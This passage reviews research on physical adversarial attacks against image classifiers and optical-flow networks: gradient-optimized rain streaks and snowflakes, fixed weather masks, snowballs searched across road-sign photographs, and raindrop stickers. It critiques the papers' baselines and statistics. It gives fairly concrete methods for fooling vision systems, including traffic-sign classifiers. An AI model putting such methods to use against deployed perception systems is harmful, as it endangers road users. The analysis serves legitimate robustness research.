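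The ordinary rain comes from a renderer that has no connection to the classifier. As Columbia University's *Rain Rendering Pipeline* describes it, the user supplies a photograph, a rough depth map, the light sources and the camera settings. The program simulates the falling drops, picks streak textures from a database and adjusts them for perspective, focus and exposure. Zhai and colleagues matched the area of this rain to the area of their own. The figures are attack success rates, the share of images that Inception v3 gets wrong:

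| Density of the optimized rain | Seeds per image | Ordinary rain, same streak area | Optimized rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 89 | 39.3% | 81.5% |
| 0.005 | about 447 | 45.5% | 98.6% |

With 1,000 images, the standard error of each figure is at most 1.6 percentage points, so gaps of 42 and 53 points are too large to be due to chance.

Ordinary rain does a lot of harm by itself, though. Random snow at Kaufmann and colleagues' medium setting lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by less than half a point, while ordinary rain here fools Inception v3 on almost two images in five. Some of those errors may have nothing to do with rain, since the competition's scoring counted any label other than the true one as a success. But a classifier had proposed the labels in the first place, so the error on clean images should be small. At the lower density, nearly half of the attack's successes could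 therefore come from the presence of rain alone.

Assuming the optimized rain fools the network on every image that ordinary rain does, it also fools the network on 70% (lower density) and 97% (higher density) of the images that are still classified correctly in ordinary rain.

### Is it optimization, or just more light?

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from optimization and not from the amount of rain. Their figures support this well if "amount" means area. The best evidence is on the diagonal of the table, where optimized rain at the lower density succeeds on 81.5% of images, against 45.5% for ordinary rain matched to a density five times as high. Going from the lighter to the heavier ordinary rain adds only 6.2 points, so ordinary rain would need far more area to catch up, if it ever did.

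The comparison between ordinary and optimized rain matches the area the streaks cover but not the light they add. Two rain layers can cover the same 2,000 pixels, with one brightening them by 0.2 and the other by 0.6. The second layer then adds three times as much light and is three times as large in L1 and L2 norm. The brightness of ordinary rain depends on the scene's light sources and the camera settings, while the optimizer chooses whatever brightness raises the loss, up to the limit on the weights, so the two can differ.

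The streaks may also differ in length, slant and texture, because two programs drew them. A fairer baseline would use the attack's own generator with random seed values, a random θ and random kernels under the same limits. The snow experiments did something similar, since their random and optimized flakes differed only in brightness values.

The attack also uses more computation than a single draw of ordinary rain, because it runs the network 20 times per image. The attacker could instead have spent those runs on 20 draws of ordinary rain and kept the most damaging one. If every image had the same 39.3% chance of failing on each draw, this would fool the network on practically all of them. But some images fail under almost any rain and others under hardly any, so the true figure must lie somewhere between 39.3% and 100%, and it's hard to guess where. Kaufmann and colleagues' random search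 did far worse than gradients even with 1,000 tries per image, which suggests that repeated draws wouldn't close the gap. However, that result was an average over eight attacks, none of which was rain.

Testing each photograph with the finished rain layer made for another one would settle most of this. The swap would keep every layer's area, brightness, slant and length, and break only the fit between the rain and the picture. If the success rate fell from 81.5% to around 40%, the fit would explain nearly the whole gain. If it stayed near 80%, the optimized rain would either be heavier in some way that area doesn't measure, or contain a pattern that works on any picture. Shuffling the weights among the streaks would help distinguish these two explanations.

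*AdvRain* (2023) provides some indirect support for Zhai and colleagues' reading. Raindrops in random positions lowered a classifier's accuracy by 3%, while drops in chosen positions lowered it by 60%. Kang and colleagues' fading snowflakes offer similar support. Arrangement probably accounts for much of the gain, though the evidence doesn't rule out a role for brightness.

### How density, length and brightness affect success

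Zhai and colleagues also varied the limits one at a time. For density, the results run from 81.5% at 0.001 to 99.9% at 0.02. Together with the figure for 0.005, and in terms of the 1,000 images, they look like this:

| Density | Seeds per image | Success rate | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 89 | 81.5% | 185 |
| 0.005 | about 447 | 98.6% | 14 |
| 0.02 | about 1,788 | 99.9% | 1 |

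The rise is expected, since an attacker with 447 seeds can always switch off the ones that don't help. With a perfect optimizer, raising a limit could never reduce the success rate. The attack saturates early. With about 89 seeds, the network already fails on four images in five, and by 447 there is very little room for the success rate to rise further.

The densest setting is the least informative test of sparse rain, because 1,788 seeds with 15 copies each would cover up to 30% of the picture. The rain may hide so much of the object that we learn less about the classifier from a failure there than from a failure under 89 streaks.

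Zhai and colleagues ran similar series for the streaks' translation and brightness. One success rate in the translation series is printed as 9.5%, almost certainly a misprint for 99.5%. A rate of 9.5% would mean that the attack nearly always failed at that streak length, although even the lightest rain in the density series succeeds on most images.

In the formula, longer streaks reach more of the picture and spread the same N copies over a greater distance. If the streak length θ doubles from 15 to 30 pixels while N stays at 15, the copies of a one-pixel seed lie two pixels apart and the streak becomes a dotted line. The limit on θ therefore affects both how the rain looks and how strong the attack can be.

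Series of this kind don't show which of the three factors contributes most to the attack, because the attacker is still optimizing the other two. Freezing one factor at random values and optimizing the rest would be more informative. Guo and colleagues' blur experiments come closer to this. Their attack fooled Inception v3 on 62.4% of images when the whole image shared one movement and one kernel, on 65.6% when object and background had separate movements and kernels, and on 89.2% when every pixel had its own kernel. If rain behaves like blur, being able to set brightness point by point along the streaks matters more than their common slant and length. This is a guess, because rain adds bright marks to a picture while blur smears what is already there, but a short experiment could test it.

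### What the construction implies for other networks

The blur experiments are useful for judging transfer too, because Guo and colleagues made every attack for Inception v3 and then showed the results to three other ordinary networks. All three are relatives of Inception v3. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Attack made for Inception v3 | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Xception |
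|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, no optimization | 34.7 | 22.7 | 18.4 | 26.1 |
| Optimized motion blur | 65.6 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |
| Optimized blur, one kernel per pixel | 89.2 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 71.2 |
| Pixel noise, MI-FGSM | 97.8 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 47.7 |

Most of the effect that optimized motion blur seems to keep on a new network is ordinary damage from blur. The attack keeps about half its strength on Inception v4, but plain Gaussian blur, which Guo and colleagues set to a nominally equal size, already fools that network on 22.7% of images. Optimization adds 30.9 percentage points on Inception v3 and only 8.5 on Inception v4.

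The same correction applies to rain. Ordinary rain fools Inception v3 on 39.3% of images and presumably fools other networks on a fair number too. The success rate of transferred rain therefore means little until one subtracts the rate at which ordinary rain fools those networks.

The version with one kernel per pixel transfers much better, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation suggested earlier for snow. If snow transfers well because a flake can't follow the pixel-by-pixel gradient of one network, finer control should hurt transfer, but in the blur experiments it helped. Guo and colleagues note that the per-pixel version produces unnatural, noise-like pictures, so it may transfer better because it damages the image more. Rain has fine control along the streaks and none between them, so that control could either help or hurt transfer.

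The optimizer also affects how well an attack transfers to other networks. Dong and colleagues compared pixel noise made for Inception v3 with and without momentum. Both versions fooled Inception v3 on every image, but momentum raised success on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. The rain attack uses the same momentum rule, so some of its transfer may come from the rule rather than the rain. Attacks also transfer better between networks of similar design. Noise made for Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2 fooled Inception v3 on 65.6% and 69.8% of images, compared with 53.6% for noise made for ResNet-152, which has a different design. Results within the Inception family therefore probably overstate how well an attack transfers to other designs.

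Guo and colleagues also tested their blur in a driving and flight simulator, where they could move a virtual camera. A real camera weights every moment of the exposure equally, so they fixed all the kernel weights at 1/N and kept only the optimized movement. The attack still fooled Inception v3 in 85.3% of cases, compared with 97.6% for the fully digital version, but success on the three other networks dropped from 82.9–90.2% to 9.7–14.6%. The freely chosen weights, which no camera would produce, seem to account for most of the transfer to other networks. Rain streaks with freely chosen brightness along their length are artificial in the same way. Zhai and colleagues also ran tests with a watering can, but no one can set the brightness of falling water at each point.

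## Moving individual flakes and streaks by gradient

Kaufmann and colleagues don't move snowflakes after placing them, and Zhai and colleagues can only rotate streaks around fixed seeds. In 2022 and 2023, Schmalfuss and colleagues used gradients to move each particle separately. They attacked optical-flow networks rather than classifiers; these networks estimate motion between video frames. But code that draws flakes and passes gradients back to their positions could also be used against a classifier. Schmalfuss and colleagues also measured how much of the damage comes from position and how much from colour and transparency, which the classifier attacks so far have not done.

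### Why a hard-edged flake has no usable gradient

Suppose a white flake three pixels wide lies on a single row of numbered pixels. A pixel lights up fully if its centre is within 1.5 pixels of the flake's centre c, and otherwise stays dark. At c = 10.3, the flake lights pixels 9, 10 and 11. At c = 10.4 it lights the same three, so the picture and the loss are unchanged, and the derivative of the loss with respect to c is zero. When c passes 10.5, pixel 9 goes dark, pixel 12 lights up and the loss jumps.

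Now the flake has a soft edge, with brightness max(0, 1 − |i − c|/2) at pixel i, so it is brightest at its centre c and fades to nothing two pixels away. In this example, the loss rises by 0, 1, 2 and 3 per unit of brightness at pixels 9, 10, 11 and 12.

| Flake centre | Loss, hard flake | Soft flake's brightness at pixels 9 to 12 | Loss, soft flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 | 3 | 0.35, 0.85, 0.65, 0.15 | 2.6 |
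| 10.4 | 3 | 0.30, 0.80, 0.70, 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 10.6 | 6 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.80, 0.30 | 3.2 |

As the soft flake moves right, the pixels left of its centre dim by 0.5 per pixel of movement, and those to the right brighten at the same rate. The derivative is −0.5·0 − 0.5·1 + 0.5·2 + 0.5·3 = 2, so the attacker should move the flake right. The same move would gain more with the hard flake, but that flake's gradient does not show this.

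Computer graphics has the same problem. *Learning to Rasterize Differentiably* (Wu, Mailee and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual test for whether a pixel lies inside a triangle as a step function, with a gradient of zero everywhere except at the edge, where it is undefined. *Soft Rasterizer* (2019) replaces the yes-or-no mask with one that changes gradually.

### Soft edges only help over short distances

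In the example, the classifier might be far more sensitive to pixel 40 than to pixel 12, but pixel 40 adds nothing to the gradient because the flake is too far away to brighten it, even after a small move. A wider flake would reach further, but it would also look blurrier.

Guo and colleagues' blur attack uses the spatial transformer from *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015). This transformer has the same limit because its bilinear interpolation uses only neighbouring pixels. In *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019) instead estimated gradients from random samples over a wider area, which let them align images from worse starting positions.

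Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, ran into this problem with an ImageNet classifier. Their attack puts translucent dots on the camera lens, and they model a dot's opacity as

α = α_max · exp(−d^β),

where d is the squared distance from the dot's centre divided by its squared radius, and β controls how sharp the edge is. With a radius of 40 pixels, the opacity 60 pixels from the centre is about 10% of the maximum when β = 1, and practically zero when β = 4.

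Li and colleagues found the loss too uneven to start gradient descent from an arbitrary place, even though every pixel in this model changes smoothly with the dots' positions. They first try each dot at 45 × 45 grid positions in 10 colours (20,250 combinations) and keep the best, then use gradient descent only to fine-tune the positions. Averaged over 50 classes, six dots lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 74% to 42%. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), an attack that casts shadows on objects does not use gradients because they vanished or exploded.

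### How the renderer draws a particle

Schmalfuss and colleagues mostly use Sintel, a dataset made from an animated film, which supplies the depth of the scene and the camera's position. Their renderer works as follows:

1. Scatter a fixed number of points through the 3D space that the camera can see in either frame.
2. Give each point a small grey picture of a particle, chosen at random from a library and turned by a random angle.
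3. Shrink the picture with distance, set its transparency according to depth, and blur it with a disc to imitate a lens that is out of focus.
4. For rain, replace each particle with 20 fainter copies spaced along its path.
5. Project each particle into both frames and draw it by bilinear interpolation, so that it can sit between pixels.
6. Hide whatever lies behind an object, then add or blend the rest into the frame.

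The 3D motions of a raindrop and the camera determine the slant and length of the drop's streak, so nearby drops leave longer streaks than distant ones.

Occlusion has the same hard-edge problem as position, because a flake is either in front of a wall or behind it. The renderer therefore multiplies the flake's picture by a visibility value:

V = 1 / (1 + exp(β(d − D))),

where d is the flake's depth, D is the scene's depth at that pixel and β is again a sharpness setting. A flake 0.05 units behind a wall is practically invisible at β = 250, the setting for ordinary rendering. At β = 30, the setting for computing gradients, it keeps 18% of its visibility. In the released code, however, only the fog command turns the differentiable version on. With the snow and rain commands, the gradient covers the effect of sliding a flake across the picture but not of bringing it out from behind an object.

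### What the attacker changes

A particle starts at position p and falls by m between the frames. The attacker adds an offset δ₁ before the fall and an offset δ₂ after it, so (leaving out the camera's own motion) the two positions are

- **first frame:** p + δ₁
- **second frame:** p + δ₁ + m + δ₂.

The "first-frame" offset δ₁ therefore moves the particle in both frames. The 2022 attack also optimizes each flake's transparency θ, and the 2023 attack adds colour γ. The particle's shape, size setting and ordinary falling motion stay fixed.

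The attacker minimizes

L = E(f′, f_target) + Σ_t (α_t/N) Σ_j ‖δ_t,j‖² / d_t,j, with t = 1, 2,

where N is the number of particles and d_t,j is the depth of particle j in frame t. E is the average endpoint error, the average distance in pixels between two motion estimates. Here it compares the network's output f′ with a false target of zero motion everywhere. The second term penalizes moving the particles, less so for distant ones, because the same 3D shift crosses fewer pixels there.

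In 2023, Schmalfuss and colleagues ran 750 steps of Adam, an optimizer that moves each variable by roughly the learning rate per step, almost regardless of gradient size. At their usual learning rate of 0.00001, a coordinate can move only about 0.0075 scene units in total, while a snowflake falls 0.2 units between frames. With a hypothetical focal length of 1,000 pixels, a flake at depth 2 could move about 4 pixels sideways.

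Even at that limit, the penalty with their weight of 1,000 would be only about 0.08 per frame for flakes at depth 2, which is small next to motion errors of several pixels. The short steps therefore probably restrict the flakes more than the penalty does. Optimizing snow for the whole Sintel test set can take several days on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

### More flakes and stronger attacks

In 2022, Schmalfuss and colleagues optimized both offsets and the transparency. The table gives the resulting distance between the network's output and zero motion, where a lower number means a stronger attack.

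| Network | 1,000 flakes | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 random flakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 7.04 | 5.44 | 4.54 | 4.14 | 3.62 | 13.29 |
| FlowNet2 | 6.33 | 4.33 | 3.19 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 21.93 |
| GMA | 8.56 | 6.38 | 4.42 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 12.25 |

For all three networks, 1,000 optimized flakes bring the output closer to zero motion than 3,000 random ones do. Adding flakes helps less as their number grows. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 lowers GMA's figure by 4.14, and going from 3,000 to 5,000 lowers it by another 2.13.

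This measure favors optimized snow, though, because random snow has no particular tendency to make a network output zero. Random snow can still change the output a lot. In 2023 Schmalfuss and colleagues measured how far it moved each network's output from the network's own estimate on the clean frames. For GMA the shift was 1.16 pixels with 1,000 flakes and 7.91 with 5,000, and for FlowNet2 it grew from 3.94 to 23.42. Some of the gain from adding optimized flakes may therefore come just from having more snow.

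### Position against transparency

With 3,000 flakes, Schmalfuss and colleagues also optimized the variables separately. The figures are again distances to zero motion:

| Optimized variables | SpyNet | FlowNet2 | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random snow) | 13.29 | 21.93 | 12.25 |
| Transparency θ | 12.74 | 19.72 | 11.98 |
| Offset after the fall, δ₂ | 6.53 | 4.72 | 6.88 |
| Offset before the fall, δ₁ | 5.26 | 4.51 | 5.76 |
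| δ₁ and δ₂ | 4.68 | 3.73 | 4.41 |
| δ₁, δ₂ and θ | 4.54 | 3.19 | 4.42 |

The offset before the fall produces 83% to 93% of the full attack's improvement by itself. Transparency alone cuts the distance by only 2% to 10%. For GMA, adding transparency to δ₁ makes the attack slightly weaker (5.95 instead of 5.76). An ideal optimizer could leave the extra variable unchanged and do no worse, so differences of about 0.2 here don't mean much.

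Some of the effect carries over to other networks. FlowNet2's distance to zero falls from 21.93 to 16.54 with snow made for SpyNet and to 14.21 with snow made for GMA. GMA's distance falls from 12.25 to between 10 and 11 with snow made for either of the other two. Snow made for the other networks does not affect SpyNet, so at least part of the arrangement is specific to the network.

### A larger step for colour and transparency

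The 2023 experiment changed the picture considerably. Schmalfuss and colleagues used 3,000 grey particles, blended them instead of adding them, and tested six networks on 115 pairs of frames. The figures below are distances from each network's estimate on the clean frames, so *higher* numbers now mean a stronger attack. (FlowNetCR is short for FlowNetCRobust.)

| Optimized variables | FlowNet2 | FlowNetCR | SpyNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
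|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 10.23 | 10.68 | 4.42 | 3.80 | 3.77 | 2.56 |
| δ₁ | 13.54 | 15.65 | 7.08 | 7.39 | 8.64 | 5.33 |
| δ₂ | 11.99 | 14.21 | 5.64 | 5.83 | 6.69 | 4.04 |
| Colour | 12.86 | 15.95 | 7.52 | 6.00 | 7.58 | 4.74 |
| Transparency | 11.70 | 14.45 | 6.75 | 5.29 | 6.24 | 3.56 |
| δ₁ and δ₂ | 14.08 | 15.87 | 7.71 | 8.27 | 9.42 | 5.49 |
| Colour and transparency | 14.06 | 16.71 | 8.94 | 7.39 | 8.99 | 5.84 |
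| All four | 14.23 | 16.01 | 7.78 | 8.32 | 9.50 | 5.71 |

The offset before the fall is the strongest single variable for four of the six networks, and colour is the strongest for the other two. But colour and transparency together are stronger than the two offsets together on three networks, weaker on two, and about equal on FlowNet2.

The step sizes help explain why. The runs that optimized only colour, transparency or both used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times the usual one. The program optimizes η = atanh(2θ − 1), which can take any value while θ stays between 0 and 1. If θ starts at 0.5, 750 steps can bring it to about 0.82 at the larger rate but only to about 0.504 at the usual rate, which is a change of roughly one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

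The runs that optimized all four variables used the smaller rate and, in effect, mostly moved particles. This would explain why optimizing everything is, oddly, weaker than optimizing colour and transparency alone for FlowNetCRobust, SpyNet and FlowFormer. It is also never more than 0.22 pixels stronger than optimizing the offsets alone.

The 2022 paper doesn't give its step size. If the step was similarly small, transparency may have come last in that experiment because it could hardly change. I give more weight to the 2023 comparison, although its step sizes aren't matched across variables either, and there is no natural way to equate an offset in scene units with a change in colour.

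### Optimized snow and rain in 2023

For their main tests, Schmalfuss and colleagues returned to white particles that add light. The snow figures below cover the full Sintel training set, while the optimized rain figures cover only the 115-pair subset. Higher figures again mean a stronger attack.

| Weather, 3,000 particles | FlowNet2 | FlowNetCR | SpyNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
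| Random snow | 11.95 | 10.29 | 6.75 | 5.03 | 4.14 | 3.27 |
| Optimized snow | 16.83 | 16.28 | 9.94 | 10.32 | 9.85 | 7.10 |
| Random rain | 10.86 | 11.52 | 4.64 | 3.50 | 2.49 | 2.05 |
| Optimized rain (subset) | 21.95 | 19.85 | 8.37 | 9.53 | 8.22 | 5.82 |

Optimization multiplies the effect of snow by 1.4 for FlowNet2 and by 2.4 for GMA. The gain for FlowNet2 is much smaller than one would expect from the drop in distance to zero, from 21.93 to 3.19. The effect counts any change in the prediction, while the attack aims for zero motion, so an attacker who maximized the change directly could presumably do more damage.

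The rain rows don't isolate the effect of optimization, because optimized snow scored up to 27% higher on the subset than on the full set. If the subset raises rain scores by as much, optimization still multiplies rain's effect by about 1.5 to 3.

Optimized snow degrades FlowNet2 and FlowNetCRobust most in absolute terms, and networks that resist small pixel noise tend to degrade most. Networks that estimate motion in finer detail, such as FlowFormer, can follow single particles instead of spreading their motion over the background.

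A network that correctly follows a falling flake also counts as disturbed under this measure. In *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark with randomly rendered weather, snow covers 60% of pixels and rain 90%, but leaving out the covered pixels lowers the disturbance score by at most 25% for snow and 5% for rain. Most of the disturbance there therefore doesn't come from networks tracking the particles. The optimized attacks could differ, since they deliberately arrange the particles.

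### Why brightness was enough against classifiers

Kaufmann and colleagues' snow attack brought ResNet-50's accuracy close to zero by changing only the brightness of randomly placed flakes. In the 2022 flow experiment, changing transparency, the closest equivalent to brightness, had almost no effect. The two experiments differed in the task, the renderer and the limits on the attacker, any of which could explain the contrast.

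δ₁ was more effective than δ₂, even though δ₁ shifts a particle in both frames and hardly changes its apparent motion, while δ₂ does change that motion. This seems to weaken the obvious explanation that moving particles works because it changes the motion the network estimates. Schmalfuss and colleagues note that δ₁ has an advantage because it affects both frames. Another possibility is that small shifts put one flake in the second frame where a different flake was in the first, so that the network matches the two and estimates no motion, an effect that an attack on a classifier would not need.

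The outputs also differ. A classifier fails once a wrong class scores highest, while the flow attack has to change the estimate over most of the picture. Optimizing colour and transparency moved GMA's output by 8.99 pixels instead of 3.77, which might also look like a near-total success on a pass-or-fail measure.

The limits on the attacker probably explain more of the contrast. Kaufmann and colleagues' attacker can remove a flake or make it much brighter. Once Schmalfuss and colleagues allowed larger changes in colour and transparency, these rivalled changes in position, even for optical flow. Limits also mattered for Li and colleagues' dots. When they let ordinary projected gradient descent change position, colour, radius, opacity and edge softness over wide ranges, it fooled ResNet-50 on 83% of street signs, but the dots became too opaque and brightly coloured for a realistic sticker.

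Grey blended particles can become darker or lighter than the background, while white additive flakes can only brighten it, so optimizing colour could change the image in more ways in the 2023 ablation than it would in the snow attack. The position gradient is also very local, but this matters less with 3,000 particles than with six dots. Some of the 3,000 will already be close to a useful place and may need to move only a few pixels, whereas a badly placed dot may have to cross half the picture.

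I suspect position matters less for classifiers than the 2022 ablation suggests. One could test this directly by drawing the same flakes on still photographs and optimizing only their position or only their brightness against a classifier, with the step size tuned separately for each.

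## Placing a few flakes, drops or snowballs without gradients

Li and colleagues had to try thousands of combinations of position and colour for each of their dots before gradients became useful. Three other attacks on classifiers never compute a gradient with respect to position. In the first, the attacker learns nothing from the model. In the second, the attacker learns the model's confidence at each placement, and in the third, its accuracy and which image regions it relies on. All three use large or opaque particles, which may hide the part of the picture that identifies the object.

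### A fixed mask and no access to the model

*fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who knows only the image size and never queries the model. The attacker makes one mask each for snow, rain and hail, and puts the same mask on every image. The particles are fully opaque. Snow and hail pixels are nearly white (249, 242, 242 out of 255), and rain pixels are light grey (208, 209, 214).

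In the snow mask, each flake is a single pixel. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the recipe works out as follows:

- Flakes appear only in every second row.
- A dense row has a flake at every third pixel (11 flakes), and a sparse row has one at every sixth (6 flakes).
- In the middle third of the image, all the rows with flakes are dense, because Marchisio and colleagues noticed that flakes crowd around the horizon in real photographs. Above and below, dense and sparse rows alternate.

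This gives 151 flakes in a regular lattice, covering about 15% of the pixels. The flakes are also larger than "one pixel" suggests, since a pixel in such a small image covers as much of the picture as a 7 by 7 block in a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph.

The rain mask uses three shapes. An X of five pixels represents a clump of drops, two pixels (touching or separated) represent a small patch, and a vertical line represents running water. A large V divides the image. The clumps are packed into the bottom corners below the V, where water tends to collect on a lens, and the other two shapes are spread more sparsely above it. A hailstone is a cluster of eight pixels.

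Marchisio and colleagues tested the masks on 200 images from CIFAR-10 with three networks: LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, ResNet-32, and CapsNet, which groups its neurons into "capsules" meant to keep track of how parts of an object fit together. They report attack success rates, which convert to these accuracies:

| Network | No weather | Rain | Snow | Hail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
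| LeNet-5 | 74.9% | 28.0% | 24.5% | 17.5% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.3% | 33.0% | 20.5% | 21.5% |
| CapsNet | 79.8% | 64.0% | 70.0% | 37.0% |

Snow lowers ResNet-32's accuracy by about 72 percentage points and CapsNet's by only about 10. The published success rates make the attack look somewhat stronger because they count every wrong label, even on images the network already misclassified without weather. With 200 images, the standard error is up to 3.5 points, so the small differences in the table don't mean much.

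The experiment uses only one amount of each kind of weather, so it doesn't show how accuracy falls as the snow gets heavier. Comparing snow with hail doesn't show this either, because the size, number and arrangement of the particles all change at once.

A mask made without any knowledge of the model does so much damage because its flakes are opaque, nearly white and large relative to the picture. The random snow that hardly affected ResNet-50 in Kaufmann and colleagues' tests was evidently mild, so these masks are closer to harsh random weather than to optimized weather.

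Comparing the snow mask with an attack that changes only a few pixels gives some idea of what the attacker loses by not using the model to place the flakes. An earlier attack, which uses evolutionary search to choose the positions and colours of three pixels, fooled ResNet-32 on 79% of images and CapsNet on 39%. The snow mask did about as well on ResNet-32, at 79.5%, with 151 flakes in a fixed lattice. On CapsNet it did worse, at 30%.

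The two sets of figures probably have different denominators, though. The one-pixel version of the earlier attack scored 19% on CapsNet, slightly below the network's error rate on clean images, so that attack's figures presumably exclude images the network already misclassified. On the same basis, the snow mask would score roughly 78% on ResNet-32 and 12% on CapsNet. If so, knowing the model matters much more for CapsNet than it appears to in the published table.

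### Trying one snowball all over a sign

Etim (2025), in *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, pastes a picture of a snowball onto a photograph of a road sign. The victim is LISA-CNN, a network with three convolutional layers trained on the 16 most common sign types in LISA, a collection of US traffic-sign images. The search needs the network's confidence scores but not its weights:

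1. Detect the outline of the sign and mark the area inside it as permitted.
2. Scale the snowball in proportion to that area.
3. Paste it at each feasible position, rotating it where that makes sense.
4. Run the classifier each time, and record its confidence if the label is wrong.
5. Keep the placement with the highest confidence in a wrong label.

The experiment used five Google Street View photographs, one for each type of sign, and nine snowballs made with three image generators. The attack succeeded in 43 of the 45 combinations.

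| Sign | Confidence without snow | Successful snowballs | Most common wrong label | Confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85% | 9 of 9 | Speed limit 25 (5 times) | 33–82% |
| Yield | 68% | 7 of 9 | Speed limit 35 (5 times) | 26–55% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 87% | 9 of 9 | Stop ahead (9 times) | 82–94% |
| Merge | 77% | 9 of 9 | Pedestrian crossing (9 times) | 96–97% |
| Turn right | 95% | 9 of 9 | Stop (6 times) | 42–84% |

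Nine snowballs on the same photograph aren't independent tests, so the experiment behind the 96% success rate effectively has five cases. The rate is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on other photographs of stop signs.

It also lacks a comparison with snowballs in random places. This would have needed no extra classifier runs, because the search already tests every candidate position. The share of positions that produce a wrong label is the chance that a randomly placed snowball fools the network. If nearly every position produces a wrong label for the merge sign, the search adds very little. If only one in a thousand does, natural snow is unlikely to fool the network, though an attacker still can.

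The full search took about 95 minutes for each snowball on the stop sign and 12 to 13 minutes on the merge sign. As a shortcut, Etim then found the best place for the first snowball and searched only a smaller area around it for the other eight. Searching a quarter of the original area cut the time for the second snowball on the stop sign from 5,608 seconds to 757. The wrong label often stays the same from one snowball to the next, which suggests that good positions carry over, but Etim reports only times for the shortcut, not success rates.

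### Raindrops at positions found by random search

The attack in *AdvRain* uses a pattern of raindrops meant for a translucent sticker on the camera lens. One pattern has to work for a whole class of objects, so the attacker looks for positions that lower accuracy over many pictures. The loop has five steps:

1. Use Grad-CAM to find the regions that matter most to the classifier's decision.
2. Draw N candidate positions at random inside those regions.
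3. Draw the drops at each candidate position, and run the classifier on the resulting images.
4. Keep the candidate that causes the most errors, and add it to the pattern.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds.

The attack isn't fully black-box because its first step uses Grad-CAM, which needs gradients from inside the network to compute how the score for a class responds to the internal feature maps. The random search that follows needs only the labels.

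The paper doesn't give the number of queries or the values of T and N. With M test images, the loop runs the classifier about T × N × M times. As a hypothetical example, 100 rounds with 10 candidates each and 50 images would need 50,000 runs.

The algorithm seems to add drops each round to the ones already chosen. If so, the search is greedy and may miss good combinations. Suppose the classifier can recognize a bird from either of its two wing bars. A drop on one bar has no effect by itself, so the search may not select it, even though a drop on each bar would cause an error.

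The drops themselves add no light. Each has the outline of a circle joined to an oval, and inside it the program applies a fish-eye distortion and replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

x′(u) = Σ_a W(a) x(u + a) / Σ_a W(a), with W(a) proportional to exp(−‖a‖²/2σ²).

Here a is the offset to a neighbouring pixel and σ sets the strength of the blur. Overlapping drops merge into one. A drop on plain sky is invisible because it averages pixels that all have the same value, but on an eye or a patterned wing it removes detail. Position should therefore matter more for these drops than for white flakes, which brighten any dark surface they land on.

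The accuracies below are for VGG-19 on ImageNet and ResNet-34 on Caltech-101, a dataset with 101 kinds of object. The area column treats each drop as a circle with a radius of 10 pixels and ignores overlaps.

| Drops | Share of the image covered | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 6% | 72% | 81% |
| 20 | 13% | 59% | 69% |
| 30 | 19% | 46% | 50% |
| 40 | 25% | 39% | 43% |

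According to the abstract of *AdvRain*, 20 drops reduce accuracy by more than 45% for VGG-19 and 40% for ResNet-34. Accuracy starts at 100%, so these figures are also percentage points, but the table shows losses of only 41 and 31 points for the smaller drops. Both of the abstract's figures hold only for drops with a radius of 15 pixels, which cover up to 28% of the picture and reduce accuracy by 63 and 45 points. VGG-19 misclassifies many clean ImageNet photographs, so to start at 100%, the test must have used only images it classified correctly, or else the results are relative to its clean accuracy.

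The comparison with random drops is weaker than the contrast of 3 points against 60 suggests. A second non-optimal arrangement caused a loss of 23 points, 20 more than the first, so a single arrangement can't serve as the baseline. A fair test would draw several hundred random patterns with the same number and size of drops, and report their average and worst results. Random placement can mislead a classifier if it is tried often enough. *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (2023) describes moving real drops at random on a pane of glass in front of a camera for five seconds per image, which produced at least one misleading frame more than half the time.

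*AdvRain* also compares its drops with the fixed weather masks on these larger images. At the same structural similarity to the clean image (a score that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern), the drops succeeded on 65% of ImageNet images and the masks on 37%. On Caltech-101 the rates were 62% and 40%. Only the drops were placed using the model, but they also look entirely different from the masks, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the search alone.

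### When the particle hides the answer

If a snowball completely covers the black symbol on a merge sign, only a blank yellow diamond remains, and no classifier could reliably name it. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* that even an optimal model may lose accuracy when something covers part of an object, because the image then contains less information.

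Let v be the part of the image that remains visible. An ideal observer picks the label y with the highest probability p(y | v). If that label is the true one, enough evidence remains, and a classifier that gets the image wrong has a weakness. If several labels are about equally probable given v, the attack has removed the evidence, and we learn little about the classifier from its error.

Road signs are a useful case because their design is standardized. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US standard for road signs, reserves the octagon for stop signs and the downward-pointing triangle for yield signs, but uses the diamond for many different warnings. According to Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook*, drivers can identify signs by shape in fog, rain or snow. Anyone who knows the rules can therefore recognize a stop sign even when its lettering is covered, but a merge sign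 without its symbol could be almost any warning.

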